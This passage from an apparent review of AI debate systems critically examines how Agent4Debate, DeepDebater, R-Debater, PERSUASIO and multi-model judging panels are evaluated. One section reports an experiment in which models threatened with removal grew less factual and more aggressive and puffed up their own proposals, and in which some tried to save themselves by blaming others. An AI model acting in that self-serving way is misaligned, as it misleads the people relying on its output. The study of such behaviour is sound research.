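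The same two teams lead both rankings. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.73, or 0.90 without the human debaters, so the models rank in much the same order whoever judges them.

The team's advantage depends more on the judge. In the Debatrix ranking, every team finishes above both single models. The human judges ranked Claude alone above the GLM and DeepSeek teams, which suggests that a better model can help more than three extra agents. They also put the DeepSeek team only 9 points above DeepSeek alone, compared with 50 points in the Debatrix ranking. That 9-point lead is much weaker evidence for the team than the 2.77 to 0.23 result in the direct comparison.

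The scores are uncertain, especially for the human debaters under Debatrix. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 550 points below their score to 64 above it, wide enough to include both last place and first. The method is probably the reason, because the Bradley-Terry model sets no lower limit on ability, so the estimate for a participant who loses every debate keeps falling. Something close to this may have happened on policy motions, where the humans scored 516 under Debatrix, compared with 1110 on motions of fact. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a new system needs about 15 debates for a fairly stable ranking, which seems optimistic for one that rarely wins.

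The human judges' ranking has narrower intervals, roughly 984 to 1056 for the human debaters and 1027 to 1098 for the Gemini 1.5 Pro team. These overlap, so the ranking supports the claim that the best teams are comparable to these debaters, but not the claim that they are better.

### Why Debatrix and the human judges disagree

Thirty of the debates set Agent4Debate directly against people, with all seven models taking part. Scores again add up to 3.

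| Verdict | Human debaters | Agent4Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Debatrix, overall | 0.42 | 2.58 |
| Debatrix, source | 0.52 | 2.48 |
| Debatrix, argument | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Debatrix, language | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Human judges | 1.22 | 1.78 |

Agent4Debate won by a wide margin in Debatrix's verdicts, which on their own would suggest that it is far better than experienced debaters. The human judges gave it a modest win, with 59% of the points. If the two sides were equally good, Agent4Debate would still lead by 18 to 12 or better about 18% of the time.

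Zhang and colleagues offer several explanations. Speech transcripts contain verbal tics, informal phrases and recognition errors, which would lower the language score. Speakers rarely read out references, which would lower the source score. The researchers suggest that these problems then carried over into the argument score. Human judges, by contrast, care most about logic and debating skill, and consider other qualities only when a debate is close.

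The first two explanations are plausible, particularly since Debatrix gave the humans no wins or ties on language. The explanation for argument is weaker, because Debatrix assesses each dimension separately, so a low language score cannot directly lower the argument score. A garbled transcript could still make the argument harder to follow, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the human judges read the same transcripts. If they did, poor transcription alone would not explain the gap, because the human judges would have coped with the same errors that misled Debatrix.

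Self-preference bias is another possibility. Debatrix, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, showed no sign of favouring its own model family, since the GPT-4o team did slightly worse under it than with the human judges. A general preference for polished, model-like prose is harder to rule out. One test would be to correct the transcripts, add the speakers' references and run Debatrix again. If the humans still lost heavily, transcription and missing citations would not be the main cause.

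The human judges' feelings about AI could have influenced their votes in either direction. Nobody told them which side was a machine, but transcribed speech is easy to tell apart from written text.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often verdicts agreed across the arena. Excluding debates with human debaters, the agreement rate between Debatrix and the human judges was 0.66, compared with 0.74 among the judges themselves. With all debates included, the figures were 0.56 and 0.73. Including debates with human debaters therefore lowered Debatrix's agreement with the judges but barely changed the judges' agreement with one another.

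These rates look better than they are because a tie from either judge counts as agreement. Suppose two judges each call a tie one time in ten and otherwise toss a coin. They disagree only if neither calls a tie and the coins differ, which happens about 40% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). They would agree the other 60% of the time without following the debate. The true rate of ties is unknown, but 0.56 may be no better than guessing, and even 0.66 may not be much better.

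The drop from 0.66 to 0.56 is also surprisingly large. If people debated only in the 30 debates against Agent4Debate, the other 170 would produce about 112 agreements at 0.66, which is already 56% of 200. Debatrix and the human judges would then have to disagree about all 30, which is impossible because both gave the team most of the points. Either people took part in many more debates, perhaps against the single models, or the measure is not a simple share of debates.

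Zhang and colleagues conclude that Debatrix is still useful for comparing models. The correlation of 0.90 makes that reasonable for a rough ranking of many systems, but with agreement of 0.66, Debatrix is a poor guide to who won a particular debate.

Debatrix also does not check whether a speech is true. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InspireDebate*, criticise it for this and propose a scoring system that adds two checks. One extracts each factual claim, looks it up on the web and calculates the share that a language model judges to be true. The other translates the reasoning into formal logic and tests whether the conclusions follow. The paper reports that the system's correlation with expert judgments is 44% higher than that of existing methods. The share of true claims can still mislead, because it gives every claim equal weight. A speech for the fat tax with nine correct statistics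 about obesity and one invented result from Denmark would score 90%, even if its whole case depended on the invented result.

### Later systems that debated Agent4Debate

Newer systems use Agent4Debate as a baseline. *R-Debater* (2025), for example, reports higher scores than Agent4Debate on all of Debatrix's dimensions. That comparison used no human judges, so the result is subject to Debatrix's weaknesses.

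People compared Agent4Debate with a newer system in a test by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*. Their system, TreeDebater, prepares for a debate by building a tree for each claim it might make. The claim is at the root, the opponents' possible replies branch off it, and the answers to those replies branch off in turn. Two scoring models rate how strongly each argument attacks or supports another. TreeDebater then calculates the strength of an argument x, looking k steps ahead, as

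f_k(x) = f_0(x) − d · max f_(k−1)(reply),

where f_0 is the argument's own score, the maximum is over the possible replies, and d is a discount, since the opponents may not reply at all. Suppose the claim that a fat tax would reduce obesity scores 0.8, the best reply, that people would switch to sugar, scores 0.6, and the best answer to that reply scores 0.4. With d at 0.5, the reply is worth 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4, and the claim is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. A claim that sounds strong but has a devastating reply would score lower. During the debate, a second tree records which points each side has made and attacked, so that TreeDebater can choose where to spend its speaking time.

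In one part of the test, TreeDebater and Agent4Debate each wrote the next speech for the same unfinished debate, and people compared the speeches. This is a cleaner comparison than a whole debate, where the motion, the side and the opponent's speeches all affect the result. In the other part, the systems debated each other in full, and the audience voted before and after. When both systems used Gemini 2.0 Flash, people preferred TreeDebater 1.5 times as often as Agent4Debate for single speeches and 3.5 times as often for whole debates.

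Some of that advantage may come from timekeeping. Openings and rebuttals had a limit of four minutes and closing speeches two, and the experimenters cut off any speech that ran over. Both systems had a rough word limit in their prompts, but only TreeDebater converted its drafts to audio, timed them and revised them to fit. Agent4Debate would have lost the end of any speech that ran long.

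## DeepDebater and R-Debater: full policy debate and retrieved arguments

Agent4Debate searches the web for its material, while DeepDebater retrieves evidence that human debaters have already used, and R-Debater retrieves their speeches. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system for American policy debate.

### Policy debate and its evidence

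In policy debate, two teams of two, the Affirmative and the Negative, argue over a broad resolution for about 90 minutes. The Affirmative proposes a specific plan for carrying out the resolution, and the Negative argues against it. The teams alternate for four constructive speeches, and after each one an opponent cross-examines the speaker. Four rebuttals follow, in which debaters may not introduce new arguments. The Negative gives the second Negative constructive and the first rebuttal in a row, and the Affirmative speaks last.

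The evidence comes on "cards". Each card contains a quotation, often several pages long, from a published source, along with a citation and a "tag", which is a short claim that the quotation should support. The debater reads out only the highlighted parts of the quotation. Roush, Shabazz and colleagues (2024), in *OpenDebateEvidence*, call tags biased summaries and note that debaters often write the tag first and then look for evidence to fit it.

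Their dataset, also called OpenDebateEvidence, holds over 3.5 million documents that school and college teams shared online between 2014 and 2022. Many are near-copies. The full set has 4.8 million rows, and a version without duplicates has about 756,000. The first release only shortened debaters' names, which did not protect their privacy, so the current release leaves out names and schools.

### How DeepDebater builds its speeches

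DeepDebater splits each team's case into parts and gives each part to a separate workflow, a small group of agents that all run on GPT-4.1-mini. The agents write search queries, read the cards that a keyword search returns, choose the best one and write an argument from it, which a Reviewer then criticises. The cycle repeats until the Reviewer accepts the argument or the workflow reaches a set number of rounds. The agents may go through hundreds of cards for one argument.

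For the Affirmative's first speech, one workflow writes the plan. Others find evidence of the problem, of why current policy isn't solving it, and of how the plan would. Further workflows build the advantages, each of which is a chain of four claims:

- Uniqueness: the benefit will not come about without the plan.
- Link: the plan would change something.
- Internal link: that change would lead to a larger result.
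- Impact: the larger result matters.

The Negative's workflows can build arguments that the plan falls outside the resolution (topicality), that it would cause new harm (a disadvantage), that another policy would be better (a counterplan) or that the plan rests on objectionable assumptions (a "kritik"). They also search for cards that contradict the Affirmative's evidence. For every later speech, the agents receive the whole transcript so far. Cross-examination has a simpler workflow with two agents, one to ask questions and one to answer them.

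### One card, used by both sides

Roush and colleagues published a sample round on the resolution that the United States, Canada and Mexico should form a union similar to the European Union. The Affirmative's first advantage is that such a union would fight organised crime more effectively. For the link, its agents retrieved a card from a 2021 article by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime about Open Balkan, a project for freer movement between Balkan countries. The article notes that police forces in the EU worked together more closely after borders opened, and recommends that the Balkan countries use Open Balkan to do the same. The Affirmative's speech presents this as support for creating new institutions above the three national governments.

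The card does credit EU bodies such as Europol, but it advises against "the creation of yet another regional law-enforcement body", at least at the outset, and recommends using existing ones. The Negative's agents retrieved the same card and used it to support a counterplan that would expand existing agreements between the three countries without creating new institutions. Their reading is better, although the card doesn't show that such agreements would be enough in North America.

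In its second speech, the Affirmative calls the counterplan a "hollow shell" and cites a different card, on joint investigations and shared intelligence, which it claims are possible only through supranational institutions. The Negative responds with a good rebuttal in its next speech, pointing out that the card's main example is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which works through partnerships with foreign police. In these exchanges, neither side mentions that both have relied on the Open Balkan card. By its first rebuttal, the Negative is claiming that the Open Balkan card "proves" regional cooperation can beat organised crime, although the card only recommends trying it.

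Other mistakes in the round are worse. The Affirmative first cites a former ambassador's testimony to show that cooperation between the three countries is precarious, then later to show that it is stable. In cross-examination, the Affirmative asks the Negative to defend its claim that the plan goes further than the EU does. The Negative answers that the plan doesn't, and that "the plan remains topical", which concedes its own argument. The Affirmative never uses this concession, and the Negative later describes its topicality argument as "uncontested". One round can't show how often such errors happen, but a Reviewer that compared each argument with its card and with the team's earlier speeches should have caught several of them. The cross-examination workflow has no Reviewer.

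### Who judged DeepDebater's wins

Roush and colleagues report three tests, only one of which used human judges.

| Material | Judge | DeepDebater | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three advantages from each side, rated from 1 to 5 | Five debate coaches | Quality 4.32, factuality 4.45, faithfulness 4.81 | Quality 3.65, factuality 3.98, faithfulness 4.05 |
| 20 simulated debates | Gemini | 17 wins | 3 wins |
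| The same 20 debates | Claude | 80% of wins | 20% of wins |
| The same 20 debates | GPT-4.1 | 83% of wins | 17% of wins |

The coaches each had over ten years' experience and had coached several championship teams. They rated the advantages without being told which ones humans had written, and Roush and colleagues ran the test three times to estimate the spread of the scores. Faithfulness measures how accurately a tag summarises its card. DeepDebater's high faithfulness score is hard to reconcile with the sample round, but the coaches may have read better material. DeepDebater replaces the usual one-line tag with a paragraph, which leaves more room for an accurate summary but may have let the coaches tell which advantages were machine-written.

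The human advantages were chosen at random from OpenDebateEvidence, which includes work from more than 1,300 schools. Roush and colleagues call their human baselines strong, but three random advantages from such a mixed collection could easily be ordinary. They also do not claim that their results are statistically significant.

Humans contributed an opening speech to each simulated debate. In ten debates, a human-written Affirmative case faced DeepDebater's Negative, and in the other ten, DeepDebater's case faced a human-written first Negative speech. The paper does not explain who wrote the human side's later speeches, and it mentions no person answering DeepDebater during these debates. If nobody competent defended the human side after its first speech, DeepDebater's 17 wins in 20 debates would be unsurprising. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because evenly matched sides would produce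 a result this lopsided about once in 800 sets of 20 debates.

The second and third judges add less than they seem to, because they read the same transcripts and so can't correct a weakness in how the debates were set up. Some of the figures are also impossible if each judge gave one win-or-loss verdict per debate. A win rate over 20 debates would have to be a multiple of 5%, so it couldn't be 83%. The kappa between Claude and Gemini couldn't be the reported 0.75 either, because 16 wins and 17 wins out of 20 can give 0.83 or 0.48 but nothing in between. The judges might have read each debate several times, but the paper doesn't mention it.

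The word "superpersuasive" in the paper's title suggests that DeepDebater changes people's minds better than other people can, which goes well beyond what the tests support. They show only that five coaches preferred a few of DeepDebater's advantages to a few human ones. Roush and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. No person judged a complete debate, and the coaches assessed written parts of a case on professional criteria, which differs from being persuaded by it. Roush and colleagues acknowledge that experts' preferences may not match lay persuasion or lasting changes of belief, and that the model judges may favour a familiar style or format.

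### R-Debater's memory of earlier debates

R-Debater's store contains 1,000 debates from ORCHID, a collection of transcripts from formal Chinese tournaments. One agent labels which of seven kinds of argument each speech uses, such as argument from example, expert opinion or bad consequences. A second agent rates how well the speech uses each kind, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

To prepare a speech, R-Debater retrieves past speeches similar to the debate so far and averages their ratings for each kind of argument, counting 0 where a speech doesn't use it. It keeps the kinds that average above 2. If four retrieved speeches score 4, 3, 3 and 0 for causal argument, the average is 2.5, and R-Debater uses those speeches as models for a causal argument. If they score 4, 3, 0 and 0, the average is 1.75, and it drops causal argument. The rule favours kinds of argument that were common and well made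 in similar debates.

Another agent summarises the opponent's reasoning as a chain of simple logical statements and looks for flaws. In a debate on whether society should encourage young workers to "rectify" workplace culture, the opponent argued that questioning the system only causes disorder. The agent labelled this a false dichotomy, although it is really an unsupported causal claim. The criticism was still useful. R-Debater retrieved the case of a company that improved through employee feedback, and replied that constructive questioning helps organisations adapt.

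After R-Debater drafts a speech, a Judgement Agent checks whether it keeps to its side, is relevant and uses the chosen kinds of argument properly, but not whether it is true. If the speech fails, the agent explains why and another agent revises it. This repeats until the speech passes.

### Results from people and from model judges

For next-speech generation, each system received part of a real debate and wrote the next speech. The 32 test debates do not overlap with the store. *R-Debater* scores the speeches with InspireScore, the scoring system from *InspireDebate*. The subjective score covers clarity, arrangement and emotional appeal, the logic score includes keeping to the assigned side, and the fact score covers the accuracy and relevance of the evidence. The table gives the scores when all four systems ran on GPT-4o. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which 20 members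 of a university debating association read speeches by the four systems and chose the best.

| System | Subjective | Logic | Fact | Overall | People's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.757 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.641 | 7.9% |
| Single model with simple retrieval | 0.761 | 0.939 | 0.609 | 0.770 | 0% |
| Agent4Debate | 0.821 | 0.913 | 0.631 | 0.783 | 15.8% |
| R-Debater | 0.842 | 0.997 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 76.3% |

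R-Debater scores clearly higher on logic, partly because its Judgement Agent checks for one of the things InspireScore rewards. On fact, simple retrieval achieves nearly all of R-Debater's advantage over the single model, and with GPT-4o R-Debater scores slightly below Agent4Debate, although the paper claims it scores highest on every dimension.

The human evaluation is the best evidence for R-Debater. The percentages fit 29, 6, 3 and 0 choices out of 38, or a multiple of these, so the sample may have been as small as two choices per person. Even so, 29 first choices out of 38 would be very unlikely if the four systems were equally good. R-Debater also had the highest InspireScore, but the two measures differed on the other systems. Nobody chose simple retrieval, although its InspireScore was far above the single model's and close to Agent4Debate's.

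These raters compared single speeches, so the only evidence about whole debates comes from Debatrix, which split two points per debate between R-Debater and Agent4Debate. R-Debater won by 1.23 to 0.77 on GPT-4o and by 1.25 to 0.75 on DeepSeek-V3. The paper doesn't say how many debates Debatrix judged. If each of the 32 test debates counted once, the GPT-4o result would be roughly 20 to 12. R-Debater would get at least that lead about 11% of the time if the two systems were equally good.

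### Whether criticism makes the difference

DeepDebater's Reviewer reviews each part of a case separately, before the parts are combined into a speech. This suits checking whether a card supports its tag, but makes contradictions between parts harder to spot. R-Debater first criticizes the opponent's reasoning, then criticizes its own draft as a whole.

Roush and colleagues never tested DeepDebater without its Reviewer or compared it with a single model using the same cards, so nobody can tell how much the criticism contributes. *R-Debater* does remove components one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini and scoring single speeches with InspireScore:

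- the full system: 0.831
- without the "Optimization Module", apparently the loop that checks and revises drafts: 0.776
- without the agent that looks for the opponent's flaws: 0.761
- without the kinds of argument: 0.528

Both forms of criticism seem to help, at least when a model is the judge. However, removing the revision loop also removes the extra drafts, which is the same problem as in Agent4Debate's ablation. The last figure is lower than the score of each of the three larger models working alone without retrieval, so removing that component may have broken the system instead of showing how much the component adds.

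The agent that looks for flaws would be easier to test fairly. Researchers could give R-Debater an equally long and confident list of flaws from a different debate. If the speeches scored just as well, the gain would not come from the specific criticisms of the opponent. *R-Debater* reports fairly good agreement between human experts and the agents that label and rate past speeches (a kappa of about 0.72 for the labels and a correlation of 0.64 for the ratings). It reports no such comparison for the Judgement Agent or the agent that looks for flaws.

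## Models against people: sounding persuasive and arguing well

Coaches rated DeepDebater, and students chose R-Debater's speeches, based on which writing they thought was better. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked whether debaters who persuade readers also argue well. They built PERSUASIO, a platform where people and language models debate in writing, and ranked the debaters twice, once by readers' preferences and once by a formal procedure that determines a winner without readers' judgments.

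### How PERSUASIO names a winner

The procedure comes from research on persuasion dialogues. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) describes these as attempts to resolve a difference of opinion by persuading the other side. The systems it covers treat a debate as a game, with rules for which moves a speaker may make, what each move commits the speaker to, and who wins.

PERSUASIO labels each sentence as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking a question, conceding or retracting. It also keeps a list of each speaker's commitments. Claims and reasons add to the speaker's list, a concession adds something the opponent claimed, and a retraction removes an item.

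Suppose a left-wing speaker claims that the state should pay for everyone's dental care, because bad teeth make people ill. The right-wing speaker objects that taxes would rise. The left-wing speaker replies that hospitals would save more than the dentists cost, so taxes needn't rise. The standard way to work out who is ahead in formal argumentation theory is to look for undefeated arguments. An argument is undefeated if every argument that attacks it is defeated. Nothing attacks the reply about hospitals, so it is undefeated and defeats the objection about taxes. That leaves the opening argument undefeated too. If the right-wing speaker then answers that dental problems put few people in hospital, this defeats the reply about hospitals. The objection about taxes is then undefeated again, and it defeats the opening argument.

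PERSUASIO doesn't make this calculation. A debater loses only by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. The right-wing speaker could have the last unanswered argument and still lose by writing "I accept that the state should pay for dental care". A speaker whose arguments had all failed could hold out for a draw, which PERSUASIO declares after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person is taking part. Robinson and colleagues call the result "logical persuasiveness", but it records whether a debater got the opponent to concede or retract.

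### Two rankings of the same debaters

The 22 debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine model systems. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each debated alone, as a team of agents, and as a team with retrieval. For each sentence the opponent writes, a team identifies the moves the rules allow and drafts three candidate sentences for each move. One agent then picks the most persuasive ones. The retrieval version adds political arguments from an earlier collection as examples and to help build a left-wing or right-wing persona.

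All 192 debates were about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models debated one another in 144 of them, people debated models in 36, and people debated one another in 12. The people didn't know whether their opponent was a machine.

For the readers' ranking, 3,234 crowd workers in the UK made three comparisons each, for a total of 9,702. In each comparison, a worker read two four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive of two speakers who had argued for the same political side. Robinson and colleagues fitted one Bradley-Terry model to these choices and another to the formal results, using the same method as Agent4Debate's rankings. In each ranking the lowest debater scores 0 and the highest 1, so the scores can be compared only within a column.

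| Debater | Readers' place | Readers' score | Formal place | Formal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 0.956 | 4 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4o team | 5 | 0.863 | 11 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o team with retrieval | 1 | 1.000 | 13 | 0.616 |
| Grok 3 alone | 9 | 0.742 | 12 | 0.639 |
| Grok 3 team | 4 | 0.920 | 3 | 0.774 |
| Grok 3 team with retrieval | 2 | 0.988 | 14 | 0.568 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 0.764 | 2 | 0.817 |
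| Mistral Medium team | 7 | 0.774 | 8 | 0.701 |
| Mistral Medium team with retrieval | 6 | 0.850 | 5 | 0.747 |
| The 13 people | 10–22 | 0–0.654 | 1, 6, 7, 9, 10, 15–22 | 0–1.000 |

Readers ranked every model system above every person. A person came first in the formal ranking but only 15th with readers. The person readers ranked highest came 20th in the formal ranking, and the person they ranked lowest came 10th.

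The two rankings put 88 (38%) of the 231 possible pairs of debaters in opposite orders. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half. As the table shows, the rankings disagree on exactly half of the pairs among the 13 people and on 22 of the 36 pairs among the nine model systems. But of the 117 pairs of one system and one person, the formal ranking also puts the system ahead in 90. So the rankings agree on little except that the models usually beat these students.

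This emphasis differs from the paper's. Robinson and colleagues write that models fall sharply under formal adjudication while people show the opposite pattern, and that people took six of the top ten formal places, though their table shows five. The systems placed 8th on average in the formal ranking and the people about 14th, and the bottom eight were all people. The results suggest that the best people were competitive with the systems, but not that people in general argued better.

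Robinson and colleagues also conclude that teams and retrieval widened the gap between the two kinds of persuasiveness. The evidence for retrieval is consistent, since all three teams with retrieval scored higher with readers and lower on the formal measure than the same model alone. Results for teams without retrieval are mixed, as Grok's team improved on both measures but GPT-4o's got worse on both. GPT-4o's result contradicts the paper's claim that these designs consistently improved readers' ratings.

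The agent that picks the sentences may partly explain this. The criteria in its prompt are tone, clarity, emotional impact, word choice, any call to action, and consistency with the team's earlier commitments, but not whether a reason supports its conclusion. In a team built this way, the agent that plays roughly the role of critic selects for what readers like.

### How far to trust the formal ranking

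The readers' ranking is the more stable of the two. Individual readers often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.19 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but each pair of debaters received 42 judgments, so the disagreements mostly averaged out. The rankings based on women's choices alone and men's choices alone are each close enough to the overall ranking that they could differ from each other on at most 17 of the 231 pairs.

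The formal ranking is based on much less data. Only 48 debates involved a person, fewer than five for each person, compared with 36 for each model system. Mistral Medium never debated a person, so its high rank is weak evidence of how it would do against one. Robinson and colleagues call their study exploratory and give no confidence intervals. This much noise would by itself make the two rankings look less alike than they are.

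In PERSUASIO, each model decides whether it has given up by labelling its own sentences and checking whether any of them concedes the debate. Robinson and colleagues chose this because people in an argument also have to recognise their own defeat, but they acknowledge that some models may be too deferential and others too stubborn. If so, an agreeable model can lose to a bad argument, much as the untrained critics in ACC-Collab approved of wrong answers. The teams' prompt ranks conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, which would also help the teams avoid defeat regardless of how good their case is.

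People concede for reasons other than logic too. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) ran 28 debates between people and a GPT-4 Turbo debater that followed a different set of formal dialogue rules. The person conceded in ten debates, but only 11% of the participants, about three people, reported changing their position. The others who conceded may have done so because they had no reply left or had lost patience.

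Turning free text into moves also introduces errors. Robinson and colleagues tested how well three models labelled 60 sentences, ten of each type, using macro-F1. For each type, F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds. Macro-F1 averages this over the six types, and a perfect score is 1. The three models scored between 0.60 and 0.62. GPT-4o did best, so PERSUASIO uses it to label people's sentences.

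Many of the errors were confusions between requests for reasons and ordinary questions, which can't end a debate. Leaving out both types raised GPT-4o's score to about 0.75, so it still made many errors on claims, reasons, concessions and retractions. Suppose the left-wing speaker writes, "I accept that taxes would rise at first, but hospitals would soon save more." Good debaters often grant a small point like this to defend a larger one. PERSUASIO uses a second prompt to check whether a concession covers the opponent's opening claim, but if that check were wrong, the speaker would lose the debate for making a sensible concession. An average over all six types doesn't show how often that happens.

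So the formal ranking measures persuasion of the opponent more than logic. It shows that the debaters who please readers most aren't always the ones who get opponents to give up. The experiment didn't test the paper's further suggestion that language models argue badly because they write one word at a time and can't plan ahead, and none of its three models was the kind that reasons at length before answering. Robinson and colleagues recommend trying a neutral adjudicator, which would remove the problem of self-judging. The ranking would come closer to measuring logic if the adjudicator also worked out which arguments were undefeated, but someone would first have to decide which arguments really attack which.

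### One model against experienced debaters

PERSUASIO's students were an undemanding test, since some of them told the researchers that they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 20 experienced debaters against a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five independent raters assessed every debate without knowing who the debaters were, picking a winner and scoring each side from 0 to 100 on 11 aspects of quality.

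The model won 51.2% of the time, so it and the people were about evenly matched. That figure fits 256 of 500 individual ratings, and 100 debates with one verdict each couldn't produce it. The five ratings of each debate tend to agree, so the uncertainty is somewhere between 4 and 10 points either way.

The model ranked sixth of 21 by average score, higher than might be expected from its 51% win rate. It scored higher than the people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most aspects of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the case was. If the average weights all 11 aspects equally, good presentation would raise the model's rank without winning it many more debates.

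This result is less dramatic than PERSUASIO's, in which every model did better with readers than every person did. The difference is most likely due to the stronger human opponents here. The result also fits Agent4Debate's matches with experienced debaters, where Zhang and colleagues found that a model judge favoured the machine far more than human judges did. Both studies used models from 2024, so their results are only a lower bound on what current models can do in a debate.

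Belluzzo and colleagues also asked the raters for their own position before and after. Raters tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued for it. The better case may have changed their minds, or they may have called a case better because it moved them. Under WUDC's manual, judges should separate the quality of a case from its effect on their own views, and these results suggest that raters don't do so easily.

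### Telling debaters that the loser will be removed

Competition may also change what models write. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told each model in an otherwise ordinary deliberative debate that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, that completing the task came first, and that the loser would "receive no benefits" and "be removed from the platform". In each round, the models read everything written so far, then wrote new proposals at the same time.

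The main group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. They worked on three tasks: factual questions that need a long search (BrowseComp-Plus), research proposals (Researchy Questions), and short essays arguing for a given position (Persuasion). Ma and colleagues measured the following:

- Accuracy, on the factual questions, is the share of responses that contain the right answer.
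- Factuality, on the other two tasks, comes from a language model that checks each claim against web search results and rates it 0, 0.5 or 1.
- Topic shift is the share of cases in which the similarity between the responses and the topic changed significantly over the rounds.
- Over-competition is the average of four scores from a model judge, for flattery, inflammatory tone, puffery (inflated claims about one's own proposal) and aggressiveness.

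In a third version, a "fair judge" scored the proposals after every round and told the models what was wrong with them.

| Task | Version | Accuracy or factuality | Topic shift | Over-competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Ordinary | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
| | Zero-sum | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| | Zero-sum, fair judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
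| | Zero-sum | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| | Zero-sum, fair judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| | Zero-sum | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| | Zero-sum, fair judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

The instruction roughly halved factuality on the essays, which are the task closest to competitive debate. Puffery rose from 0.50 to 1.80, inflammatory tone from 0.24 to 1.62 and aggressiveness from 0.14 to 1.17, while flattery fell slightly. The effect on factual questions was much smaller. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because the models can converge on a right answer when there is one, which is plausible. Topic shift fell on the research proposals, so it didn't rise on every task.

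The fair judge reduced over-competition on every task and recovered part of the lost factuality, but it halved accuracy on the factual questions. Ma and colleagues think the judge's comments made the models converge too early and discouraged the guesses that a hard search needs. Another possibility is that the feedback taught the models over the rounds to sound surer of wrong answers, because the judge had no answer key and was prompted to score confidence as well as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Ma and colleagues didn't try the judge in the ordinary debate, so it is also unclear how much of its effect, if any, depends on competition.

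Another judge, which always praised a favoured model whatever it wrote, made several of the models more flattering. When the models themselves voted out the worst proposal, over-competition in the essays fell to about 0.70, close to the level with the fair judge. But by the third round, the models' explanations of their votes contained much more open ambition to win and more attempts to save themselves by blaming others.

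Only the version with voting removed losing models from the debate. In the other versions the threat was just a few sentences in a prompt, so the models may partly have been playing the part it described. The instruction also combines a contest with a threat, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by rewarding them for winning, and what such debaters learn depends on what their judge accepts. The result therefore applies more directly to systems that rely on prompting, where telling a model to win at all costs can make its speeches less accurate, at least on motions with no right answer.

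### What a win with an audience is worth

Readers can assess the parts of a debate consistently and still disagree about who won. De Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators go through 51 debates argument by argument. The annotators agreed very closely on matters such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether the speaker had dealt with objections (weighted kappa 0.86), but much less on the winner (0.41). In 73% of cases, they chose the side whose arguments had earned more points. In the rest, the points were level or something else decided their choice.

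Four language models did the same task and were less consistent than the annotators. On average, the winner they picked matched the points they gave 55% of the time. They also picked the machine as the winner in 62% of cases, compared with 37% for the annotators. The machine always spoke second in these debates, so a preference for the later speaker would look the same as a preference for machines.

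What an audience knows about the speakers also matters. De Wynter and Yuan turned the debates into audio with two similar voices, so that tidy typing gave no advantage, and played them to three groups of five people. Listeners who didn't know that a machine was involved said they had changed their position in 62% of cases, compared with about 34% in the two groups that knew or had been warned. Fifteen listeners are too few for a firm estimate, and the two informed groups' ratings of agreement showed no overall change after the debates. But all three groups heard the same arguments, so the quality of the arguments can't explain a difference of this kind.

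A win on persuasiveness is therefore evidence of how speeches fare with a particular audience against particular opponents. PERSUASIO's readers preferred the models' writing, and that result is useful to a developer who wants speeches such readers will like. It is weak evidence that the speeches were accurate or that their reasons supported their conclusions, because readers can prefer a speech for its clarity and confidence without checking either. Researchers could test whether argument quality mattered by inserting a false statistic or a broken inference into a winning speech, keeping the style the same, and giving both versions to new readers. If the flawed version won just as often, the original win had little to do with the quality of the argument.

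## D3 and other panels: several roles for the judging

A developer who distrusts one model's verdicts can divide the judging among several models. The models might confer on a verdict, argue for rival answers before a judge, or vote. Researchers compare each design with a single model judging alone, usually by measuring how often the verdicts match people's.

### Referees that confer

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives copies of one model different personas and has them discuss which of two chatbot answers is better. These referees have no assigned sides, so this is deliberative debate about a verdict. By default, two referees take turns speaking, twice each, and don't have to agree at the end. ChatEval counts their votes, or averages their scores if the task is to give a score.

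The main test used 80 open-ended questions. Three people compared the two answers to each question, and their majority verdict served as the correct one.

| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| FairEval | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| ChatEval | 60.0% | 63.8% |

ChatEval beats a single model by five questions with ChatGPT and by two with GPT-4. FairEval, which corrects a single model's verdicts for position bias among other things, comes within one question of ChatEval both times. The three people matched the majority verdict 71.7% of the time on average, even though their own verdicts counted toward it.

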